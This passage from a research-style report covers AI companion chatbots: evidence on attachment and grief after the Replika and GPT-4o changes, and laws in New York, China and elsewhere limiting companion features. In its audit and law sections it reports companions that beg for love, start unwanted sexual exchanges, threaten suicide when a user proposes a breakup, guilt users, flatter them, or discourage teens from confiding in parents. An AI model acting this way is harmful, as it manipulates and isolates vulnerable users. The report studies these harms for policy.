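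Loneliness creates the same problem in studies of companion AI. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and that 40% of the lonely people and 10% of the others use a companion. A survey would find that 80 of the 160 users are lonely, or half, compared with 14% of non-users, even if the companions had no effect on anyone. If the companions had cured 20 of the lonely users, 38% of users would still be lonely.

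Following people over time solves only part of the problem. A divorce, for example, may lead someone to start using a companion and also make them lonelier. People who join a study at an unusually low point also tend to improve whatever they do, which can make a useless chatbot look helpful. Phang and colleagues suspect this happened in their trial, where participants with the least social contact at the start tended to have a little more by the end.

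Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people often start getting emotional support from AI by accident, for example when someone asks an assistant to help with a tense email and ends up complaining about a colleague. They cite a US survey in which about 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports that such conversations make up about 3% of the total on ChatGPT and Claude. Lonely people are overrepresented among these users but are far from the only ones. If these conversations start by accident, loneliness would matter less to who has a first one, but people with nobody else to talk to would still have more reason to come back for another.

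### Signs of addiction in Reddit posts

For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions and sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and philosopher. They also looked for six signs of behavioural addiction, including using the chatbot to manage mood, anxiety without it and failed attempts to quit.

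Chatbots in the role of romantic partner were often associated with mood management (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life, including damage to relationships and personal goals, was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). If these differences are real, a law aimed only at romantic chatbots would miss some of the harm. But people whose lives are already disrupted may be more likely to ask a chatbot to coach them.

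The researchers inferred every sign from what people wrote, without interviewing or diagnosing anyone. Over 60% of the posts came from a single Replika community. The researchers included posts from the Character.AI community only if they were popular, and dramatic stories may attract more votes than dull ones. The percentages therefore describe Reddit posts and can't be used to estimate how common addiction is among companion users.

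### What users encounter in the apps

Audits show which features commercial apps contain. Rauh and colleagues chose five apps from a list of more than 130, then signed up for each, explored the free version and paid for a subscription. They also stayed off the apps for 4 hours and then 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. They counted 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information across the five apps.

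Replika shows its character in a furnished room and gives it a diary, as if the character had a life while the app was closed. When a chat ends, HiWaifu shows a pop-up offering similar characters. Linky has daily tasks and slot-machine games, and sends users messages from strangers who may be people or AI. A regulator could ban several of these features without changing the conversation itself.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. Some companions begged for love or started unwanted sexual exchanges, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The excerpts are better evidence than memory alone. But the sample was small, and the researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about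 their relationships, so the study can show that these things happen but not how often.

Neither study measured whether these features increased attachment. Clingy companions may make users more attached, or users who are already attached may put up with clinginess that would lead others to delete the companion.

### Attachment to a plain chatbot

If attachment depended mainly on human-like cues, people should feel little attachment to a chatbot with few such cues. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users of AI companions about their own companion, including how attached they felt to it. They then asked 110 of these users to chat once a week for four weeks with Study Bot, a chatbot with no special companion design. About a quarter of the 110 dropped out.

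At first, people saw Study Bot quite differently from their own companion, but from the third week their ratings of the two began to converge. Those who thought highly of their own companion also tended to think highly of Study Bot. People who already have a companion may bring their habits and expectations to the next chatbot they use. A rule that made every chatbot plainer might help them less than it helps newcomers.

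The study had no comparison group of people without a companion, so it can't show whether newcomers would respond differently. Participants also answered similar questions every week, and may have given similar answers out of habit. The result fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that some people wanted to say goodbye even to the coldest chatbot, but their randomised trial also found that warmer chatbots produced more attachment. Human-like cues probably strengthen a bond that can form without them.

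### Replika removes erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content, and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Later that month, Replika tightened its age checks and abruptly removed erotic role-play, a paid feature that mattered a great deal to many users, for everyone worldwide. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

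*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. The researchers used software to classify the emotion in 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. De Freitas also worked on the study of manipulative goodbyes.

| Reddit posts about Replika | Before the removal | After the removal |
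|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38% and stayed high for nearly a month. It did not rise like this at the same time in 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023. The removal therefore very likely caused the change in what people posted, although De Freitas and colleagues caution that this kind of comparison cannot prove it.

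Some of the distress was serious. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines, and users wrote of heartbreak and rejection. The researchers read 100 of the posts that the software had classified as sad, and 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion. They read another 100 that seemed to concern problems such as depression, and 32 linked a mental health struggle to the changes. But posts about refunds were far more common than posts about mental health, which means that much of the reaction was ordinary anger at losing something people had paid for.

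The posts don't show how many people cancelled, moved to another app or needed treatment. They came from 3,784 users, while Replika had about 2.5 million active users by the researchers' count. The data end in February, before the company restored the feature, so they can't show whether restoring it helped.

In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 companion users to imagine an update to their app. They told about half of them, chosen at random, that the companion had become cold and uninterested, and the rest that it had not changed. Without an option to go back to the old version, the first group scored 51 out of 100 for mourning and the second group 8. The option lowered the score to 39 for a cold companion but raised it to 16 for an unchanged one, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. Participants were only predicting how they would feel, but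 the results suggest that letting users go back to the old version reduces their distress without eliminating it.

An improvement to a companion can also feel like a loss to its user. In another of their experiments, people who were told their companion now understood language better scored 21 for mourning, compared with 14 when nothing changed. The score was 40 when the improved companion could also be in love with more than 600 other users at once.

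### OpenAI replaces GPT-4o

GPT-4o powered an assistant rather than a companion app, but some users had become just as attached to it. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives the main dates.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users |
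| Days later | After protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users |
| Late September 2025 | OpenAI confirmed that it might switch emotional conversations to another model, whichever one the user had chosen |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

OpenAI changed many features at once when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and people who used ChatGPT for work had their own reasons to object. But OpenAI presented less "emotional reliance" as one of the new model's improvements, so the replacement resembled the sort of change a law might require.

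In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the first protest using 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Losing the choice of model also angered people. Posts that mentioned this loss were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. About half of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", made such demands. This is a small sample, but it suggests that some of the protest was a reaction to being overruled, as reactance theory predicts.

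Wu followed the movement for longer, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February, even though OpenAI had given about two weeks' notice this time, and then declined gradually. An AI model classified the posts, and a post could give two reasons for keeping GPT-4o. Among the 22,879 that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equal alternative.

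Only 2.3% of the posts that the model could interpret were mainly about alternatives, such as switching to another chatbot. Lai also found few stories of switching, and suggests that people who saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o could not move it to another chatbot. But neither study measured how many people switched. Someone who has settled happily on another chatbot has little reason to keep posting under a hashtag people use to demand the old one back.

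Many users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" or "robotic". According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), no earlier published study had tested the claims behind these complaints. Smokers in Saudi Arabia were just as sure that their cigarettes had changed, when only the packs were different. OpenAI did replace the model, so its users had better grounds for complaint, but their expectations may still have affected how cold the new models seemed.

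### Why abrupt endings hurt

In *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), researchers at MIT used an AI model to search 307,717 posts in five Reddit communities for accounts of losing or leaving a companion. They then read about 800 posts closely, until they found no new patterns.

They draw on ambiguous loss, a concept the psychologist Pauline Boss developed for cases in which someone is neither clearly present nor clearly gone. After an update, the app still opens and the companion still answers to its name, but it behaves like someone else. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company that ran it and believed the real one was trapped behind the new restrictions, which gave them a reason to keep trying to rescue it.

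Some users kept trying to restore their companion for a long time. One repeatedly loaded old conversations into a chatbot to bring a companion back, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again", and described this as an addiction. Others moved their companion to another service by copying over its description and chat history, and one reported having partly "reincarnated" it on Gemini. A removal can therefore lead users to substitute another service even when they insist that their companion is unique. People who accepted that the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

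People who ended the relationship themselves also seemed to find it easier to move on. A married man deleted an app in which he played a prince protected by a female knight because he was spending more and more time on it. He felt empty afterwards, but he had chosen to leave. Another user left after a companion had helped them realise they were transgender and given them the confidence to tell people.

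Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend that companies phase out old versions gradually, let users keep their conversations and make it clear when a relationship is over. They have not tested whether these steps reduce distress. Comparing chosen endings with imposed ones may exaggerate the value of control, because people who decide to leave are probably more ready to leave than people whose companion disappears overnight.

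Their advice is also hard to combine with the option to revert that De Freitas and colleagues tested. Being able to revert reduced mourning in an imagined scenario, but the Reddit posts suggest that hope of getting the old version back keeps some people stuck. Keeping the old version available until a fixed date might avoid both problems, though nobody has compared the two approaches.

### What grief says about harm

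Opponents of feature removal would be partly right to cite this grief as harm caused by the rule, and supporters would be partly right to cite it as proof that the attachment was already harmful.

Removing features caused distress. Many Replika users despaired in the same week, after the company changed the app, and would not have done so then if it had left the app alone. Their attachment was also a cause, since the same update meant little to casual users. Companies also change and close products for commercial reasons, so attached users are at risk even if no law requires a change.

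But grief alone does not make an attachment harmful. People grieve for friends and pets, and in a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 120 Replika users expected to mourn a pet more than their companion (75 compared with 64 out of 100). Signs of trouble before the removal, such as failed attempts to cut down or neglected relationships, would be better evidence of harm. A few of the Reddit posts describe such signs, but most studies of the removals began with the protest and contain little information about how people were doing before it.

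The distress companion users feel when features are removed is partly comparable to nicotine withdrawal, which makes people miserable for a while. Doctors see withdrawal as a reason to help smokers through quitting, not to keep them smoking. But nobody has shown that companion users' lives improve once the distress fades. Someone who returns to old friends has probably gained from the removal, while someone who had no friends may have lost their only source of comfort.

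The removals are also a poor guide to how a rule would affect people who are not yet attached to a companion. These people would have nothing to grieve for, and a study of protest posts would not capture any benefit to them.

### Users who simply moved on

Forum studies over-represent people who care enough to write. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so Wu's accounts make up fewer than one in 100,000 users. Most of the others may not have noticed the change, or may have been only briefly annoyed. Some may have been deeply upset and told nobody, so total distress could also be greater than the posts suggest.

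Poonsiriwong and colleagues began with 830,448 posts, but 63% had been deleted or removed or had no text. Some of the deleted posts may have come from people who recovered and felt embarrassed by what they had written. The researchers also usually couldn't tell what happened to people after they posted, so someone who was desperate in February and fine by April would count only as desperate.

The companies could answer many of these questions with their own records, which none of the studies of Replika or GPT-4o had. These records show who used a feature heavily before its removal and whether those people then used the product less, left or carried on as before. Phang and colleagues showed that OpenAI can follow thousands of users for months without anyone reading their conversations. By combining such records with surveys before and after a removal, including of people who had left, companies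 could learn whether the most attached users recovered.

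## Laws that remove chatbot features, and how AI companies responded

New York and China have gone furthest in using the law to make chatbots less appealing. New York has listed features that companies may not offer to minors, or to anyone whose age they have not checked. China's rule also protects adults. It bans companies from inducing emotional dependence but leaves them to work out which features do so. The Chinese rule took effect on 15 July 2026 and New York's is due to start on 1 January 2027, so the first evidence of how companies comply comes from China.

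### New York's twelve features

On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). The bill lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Some make a chatbot attractive, and others expose young people to dangerous content.

| Banned feature | Main effect of the ban |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | Removes appeal |
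| Claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them | Removes appeal |
| Personal opinions and emotional appeals | Removes appeal |
| Flattery and sycophancy | Removes appeal |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Removes appeal |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Removes appeal |
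| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature | Removes appeal |
| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general adds them | Removes appeal |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | Some of both |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | Blocks dangerous content |
| Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Blocks dangerous content |
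| Sexually explicit content | Blocks dangerous content |

Eight of the twelve bans mainly make chatbots less appealing, though the public case for the law relied heavily on dangerous content. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that, at the signing, Hochul shared a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) points out that the governor's press release did not mention the bans on flattery, personal opinions and engagement tactics.

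The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports the bans on chatbots claiming emotions and relationships more than it supports the memory limit. The memory limit is also one of the strictest rules. An AI tutor that remembered from last week's session that a pupil has dyslexia would appear to break it.

The list may miss an effective way to keep users in a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues tested manipulative goodbyes, and the kind that kept people chatting longest hinted that there was something left to say. A chatbot can give such a hint without expressing emotion or claiming a relationship, and the law bans engagement tactics only when they override safety guardrails. The attorney general can add features to the list, but only if they simulate companionship or deceive minors. The law also does not mention points, daily rewards or notifications.

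Teenagers could still talk to a chatbot about their feelings under New York's law, which stops the chatbot from raising a user's emotions unprompted but lets it respond directly if the user raises them. "That sounds painful" would probably be acceptable, whereas "I'm worried about you" would suggest that the chatbot has feelings. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a Rand study which found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

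### Which chatbots and users the law covers

S9051B applies to any generative AI system with a text or voice interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". New York's earlier companion law, in force since November 2025, is much narrower. It covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue, according to *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo against the new bill from The Business Council, a New York business association.

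The new definition seems to include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, although Bot Mutiny found no ruling or regulation that settles the question. S9051B exempts chatbots used only for customer service, only for research, technical or efficiency help, or only for a business's internal purposes. The first two exemptions apply only if the chatbot cannot discuss anything else, so a shop's returns bot that can also talk about a customer's personal life does not qualify.

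The law lets a company offer the listed features only if it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. A company therefore cannot escape the law by never asking users their age, and anyone who skips or refuses the check, whether 15 or 45, must get the restricted version. The law defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the company actually knows to be under 18. If a 15-year-old gets past a sound check with a parent's identity card, the company has probably not broken the law, because it does not know the user's real age.

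Until the state issues detailed rules, companies must check users' ages by a reasonable method that is hard to get round. They may take a user's word only when the user claims to be a minor. They must offer more than one method, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards.

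Adults in New York would start with a plainer chatbot and have to prove their age to get the full one. The most attached adults have the strongest reason to do so, so the law may change the chatbot mainly for adults who care least about the missing features. Passing the age check also lifts the law's bans on dangerous content. Adults keep some protection under the 2025 law, which requires companion AI companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services and to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human, according to WSHU (2025).

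### Penalties and the start date

Only New York's attorney general can enforce S9051B. The office can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, restitution and any profits from the violation. It can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

The text does not define what counts as one violation. If each affected minor counted as one, a chatbot with 1,000 such users could cost its maker up to $25 million. If each message counted, the total could be far higher. The 2025 law allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. A breach lasting a year could therefore cost up to about $5.5 million.

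The bill sets a start date of 1 January 2027, which ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) also gives. Bot Mutiny mentions a news report that gave 1 June instead, and notes that an approval memo accompanying the bill may change the date. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) explains that New York governors can negotiate changes, known as chapter amendments, to bills that have already passed. A memo can record such an agreement, but the date in the bill stands unless the legislature amends it.

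### What business groups opposed

The Business Council sent legislators its objections in May 2026, before they finished amending the bill. The final version addressed two of the main objections.

| Objection in May | What the signed law does |
|---|---|
| Banning "I", "my" and "me" would break ordinary conversation | Drops the ban |
| Private lawsuits with punitive damages would expose companies to unlimited costs | Leaves enforcement to the attorney general |
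| The definition includes tutors, coding tools and voice assistants | Keeps the broad definition |
| "I think you did a great job on that answer" would count as a personal opinion | Keeps the ban on opinions |
| The 12-hour memory limit would harm customer service and accessibility features | Keeps the limit |
| Age checks would make adults hand over sensitive data | Keeps the checks but requires companies to delete the data |
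| A chatbot that says it is an AI could still break the law | Offers no exemption for disclosure |
| Companies would have no chance to correct a mistake before a penalty | Still gives them none |

The objection about education is serious. The law has no general exemption for schools or tutoring, and The Business Council argues that pupils who can't afford a private tutor would lose most if companies withdrew AI tutors. But the council overstates its case when it claims the bill would "effectively ban minors" from useful technology. An AI tutor can explain fractions and mark an answer correct without offering an opinion, and participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found cold chatbots as helpful as warm ones.

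A company can't guarantee that a language model will never flatter a pupil or express an opinion. Each lapse could bring a $25,000 penalty, so some companies may find it cheaper to block minors than to build a plainer chatbot for them. Minors would then lose homework help along with the features the law targets.

The Business Council's argument for a disclosure exemption is weaker. The Council wants liability only where a chatbot has deceived someone. But in experiments on sycophancy by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not reduce its influence on them, so disclosure would not address that problem.

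The sponsors responded most concretely by amending the bill, which Senator Kristen Gonzalez had developed with the attorney general and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* shows that the original version restricted chatbots' use of pronouns and let users sue. According to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), the sponsor's memo defended the remaining bans on features by describing chatbots that simulate sadness when young users neglect them, so that guilt keeps the users talking.

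Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, told ABC News that it was unclear under the law "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general could clarify some of this in regulations.

Despite the opposition, the Assembly passed the bill unanimously on 5 June, a few days after the Senate did, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Lobbying may have worked better in other states. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the New York bill, said that large technology companies had "killed or gutted" chatbot bills "in state after state" that year.

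### Free speech and lawsuits

US laws on chatbot features must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Several of New York's bans are vulnerable because they depend on what the chatbot says. For instance, a chatbot may give a teenager a fact but not a personal opinion. If a court treated the replies as protected speech, it could require the state to show that no less restrictive rule would protect children equally well.

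In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following a long romantic exchange with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, saying she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case left that question open.

US courts have upheld some laws restricting other products for minors and blocked others. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. Later that year, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court let California enforce most of its restrictions on addictive social media feeds for minors. It blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default because it considered this a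 restriction on content. By the same reasoning, a court might accept limits on notifications or rewards more readily than limits on what a chatbot says.

States are also using older consumer protection laws. Eight sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Gioino's *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* (2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT pushes teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends. OpenAI said it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Before that, Kentucky's attorney general had reportedly filed the first state lawsuit against a companion chatbot company (JD Supra, *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*).

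### Other US states

Twelve states, including New York in 2025, had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Nine of the laws take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Ten give minors extra protection, generally by requiring reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards that maximise engagement.

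| Rule | Whom it protects | Main limits on design |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | All users | Reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a human |
| California, SB 243 | All users, with extras for known minors | Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI; for minors, break reminders every three hours and safeguards against sexual content |
| Oregon and Washington, from 2027 | Mainly minors | Limits on reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment |
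| Connecticut, from 2027 | Minors | No companion that could foreseeably engage in listed harmful interactions |
| New York, S9051B, from 2027 | Minors and users of unconfirmed age | Twelve banned features |
| China, from July 2026 | All users, with extras for minors | No design that induces dependence; break reminder after two hours; no virtual partners or relatives for minors |
| UK, planned | Under-18s | No romantic companion chatbots; limits on similar features in other chatbots |

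The Oregon and Washington laws target some features that prompt users to return and that S9051B does not name. A company could remove reward points and pleading messages while leaving the rest of the conversation as warm as before.

California added a different kind of law in September 2026. Companies must assess a chatbot's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, ABC News reports. The law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour and requires better parental controls, Gluck told LaCasse. Auditors can catch harmful features that no legislator thought of, but New York's list gives companies a clearer idea of what to remove.

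In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) sort the rules into three groups. "Locks and blocks" keep minors out or filter content, relational measures address unhealthy bonds with chatbots, and accountability measures make companies document and answer for their risks. They argue that good regulation needs all three, and found that none of the regulatory systems they studied fully combined them. Australia's code, for example, was strong on access and accountability but did less about harmful relationships. S9051B, which they did not assess, is much stronger on relational measures than New York's 2025 law.

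They also want companies to owe users a general duty of care. Like a packaging law that bans everything it does not expressly allow, this duty would cover features that companies have not invented yet. It would also leave companies less certain about what they may do.

### The UK's planned ban

In June 2026 the UK government said it would ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots. The restriction could apply to assistants like ChatGPT, but nobody has yet defined "intimate functionalities", according to *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026).

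McStay, a professor who studies technology that responds to emotion, thinks the focus on romance is mistaken. He and Vian Bakir screened 1,279 UK teenagers in 2025 and found that 1,009, or 79%, had used an AI companion. The figure is high because their definition included assistants such as ChatGPT, which 78% of the users named. Advice was the most common reason for using one, and romance and sex were the least common, at around 5%. About 7% were withdrawing into these relationships.

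If the survey is right, a ban limited to romantic apps would miss most teenagers who confide in a chatbot. It might still protect a small group at higher risk, since the reasons people give for using chatbots don't show which uses cause the most harm.

McStay proposes regulating "emulated empathy", meaning design that makes a chatbot appear to care when it can't. He recommends a technical standard from the engineering body IEEE, whose measures include explaining to users at the start that the chatbot only appears to care, repeating this in long sessions, and looking for early signs of dependency. He chaired the group that wrote the standard, so he is not a neutral judge of it. The explanations may achieve little by themselves, since 77% of the teenagers in his survey already knew that AI cannot feel.

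### China's rule on dependence

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued interim measures on human-like AI services in April 2026. The measures cover services that sustain emotional interaction while simulating a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. They exempt customer service and tools for answering questions, work or research, unless these involve sustained emotional interaction.

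Article 8 forbids companies to induce emotional dependence or addiction by "excessively catering to users", or to damage users' real relationships. It also forbids emotional manipulation that pushes users into decisions against their own interests. These bans apply to users of all ages. They cover the effects of a design rather than listing features, so a company can't avoid them by inventing a new feature. But a regulator has to decide when affection becomes excessive and whether the chatbot caused a user's dependence.

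The more specific duties are easier to check:

- Companies must tell every user that they are talking to an AI.
- They must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and warn those who show signs of overdependence.
- They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14.
- They must provide a minor mode with time limits, reminders of reality and alerts to guardians.

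The two-hour reminder will miss people whose attachment is harmful but whose chats are short.

China also checks companies before harm occurs. A company must file a safety assessment when it launches a service, adds features, or passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must confirm the filing before they list an app. The assessment covers eight areas, including how long people use the service, but Just Security notes that emotional dependence is not one of them. Officials may therefore judge dependence by hours of use.

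### The July shutdowns

China's largest AI companies responded by removing user-made personas, the feature most likely to cause trouble, while keeping their general assistants. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its personas on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Qwen, with about 166 million, closed theirs as the rule took effect on 15 July.

The rule did not name custom personas or ban them for adults, but the companies apparently decided that shutting them down was safer than arguing about what counted as sustained emotional interaction. A broad duty can therefore remove more of a chatbot's appeal than a detailed list of banned features would. However, the companies decide which features to remove, and they may choose the ones that are easiest to delete.

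Users of Doubao and Qwen had about ten days' notice, less than OpenAI gave before it finally retired GPT-4o. On the social network Rednote, some mourned personas they had modelled on dead relatives and trained for years to speak in their voices. Others were angry at losing a companion they saw as a lover, while some parents of young children felt relieved. As with Replika, such posts don't show how most users fared.

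ByteDance also directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, a companion app it owns. Chinese media reported that Maoxiang had its own review and anti-addiction system. However, the app's privacy policy of 15 July stated that the company "may" require age checks, and that the minor mode stayed off unless users identified themselves as underage or someone switched it on. Beijing Daily found that only four personas remained in that mode: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a classical Chinese tutor and a homework helper. Minors could still avoid this mode by registering with an adult's identity or phone number, as young gamers in China have done.

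The move to Maoxiang could work against the rule's purpose, because people who talked to a persona inside a general assistant now have a reason to install an app built around personas. Separating the two products may still help newcomers, since someone using Doubao for homework is less likely to come across a virtual lover.

Smaller apps kept running after the shutdowns. Just Security warns that users may move to them, but gives no figures on how many have. ByteDance could report how many users moved between two of its own apps, since it owns both the one that lost the personas and the one it recommended instead.

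### Changes outside China

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar people under 18 from its main product, open-ended chats with its characters, by late November. Until then, it would limit their chats, initially to two hours a day. This restricted access rather than removing features, since adults kept the same characters.

OpenAI has gone further towards changing its product. Just Security reports that ChatGPT may place users it identifies as probably under 18 in a teen mode designed to reduce their exposure to romantic and sexual role-play, graphic content and depictions of self-harm. Fraser and colleagues consider OpenAI's policies world-leading on unhealthy relationships with chatbots but weak on transparency and accountability. The company sets these policies itself and can change them, which makes outside checks more important.

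Since December 2025, OpenAI has let adults turn ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm up or down. People who find the chatbot too affectionate can make it cooler without waiting for a law, but those who are most attached to it can make it warmer. Users who never change the settings get the default, which S9051B will in effect set for users in New York who have not proved their age.

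## How far the tobacco evidence applies to chatbots

Research on cigarette packs is a good guide to whether a rule can make a chatbot less appealing, but a poor guide to whether the rule would reduce harmful attachment. The table grades how well the evidence transfers at each link of the causal chain and for three conditions that affect the whole chain. "Strong" means that the two cases work similarly, "partial" that they differ in ways that could change the size of the effect, and "weak" that the tobacco evidence gives little guidance.

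| Step | What happened with tobacco | Transfer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation to appeal | People found plain packs less attractive in almost every study | Strong | A name, icon or avatar is a wrapper much like a pack |
| Conversation to appeal | Plain packaging left the cigarette alone, but flavour bans changed the product | Partial | Warmth is part of the product, as flavour is, but people want different amounts of it |
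| Appeal to use | Appeal fell a lot; smoking fell a little or not at all | Partial | Habit sustains both, but chatbots contain no nicotine |
| Use to attachment | Nicotine causes most of the dependence | Weak | The bond grows out of the conversation, and hours of use predict it poorly |
| Attachment to harm | Less smoking means less disease | Weak | Some attached users benefit |
| Warnings | Larger warnings arrived with Australia's plain packs and may explain part of the effect | Weak | Most users already know that they are talking to software |
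| Substitution | Some smokers chose cheaper brands, and some vapers turned to cigarettes | Partial | Chatbot users can switch too, and can also rebuild the old product themselves |
| Inspection | Officials can check a pack by looking at it | Weak | A chatbot writes something new every time |

### Warmth is part of the product

A smoker can throw away the pack and still enjoy the cigarette. In a chatbot, most of the appeal is in the replies. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested this by comparing eight versions of an AI that helps people make decisions, each with a different mix of human or machine-like name, photo and writing style. The writing mattered most. People rated one version that wrote like a person as more human than two versions that wrote like machines. The margin was about the same whether the machine-like writing came with a machine-like name and photo or a human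 name and photo. The differences were modest, since the design explained only 1.6% of the variation in ratings.

A rule limited to names and avatars would therefore leave the strongest of these cues in place. The best evidence about a rule on the conversation itself comes from the feature trials and, less directly, from flavour bans.

Lawmakers also have to know which cues to remove. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people in different countries what makes a chatbot seem human. Some mentioned typos and, in certain cultures, a lack of emojis, neither of which is on New York's list.

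Even for cigarettes, Chipty's results conflict with those of Underwood and colleagues on whether plain packs reduced smoking. Chatbot use might depend more on appeal than smoking does, because chatbots contain no addictive drug. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gives some support for this. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average as after other messages. But people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to flirt, and the users studied were hardly typical, since some exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

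The tobacco evidence is less useful for understanding how use becomes attachment. Hwang and colleagues found that a companion's psychological impact was most strongly associated with how much users saw it as able to think and act, felt a mutual awareness with it, and engaged with it. Social qualities mattered, but so did technical ability and responsiveness, which a ban on flattery or claims to have feelings would leave unchanged.

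### Some users benefit

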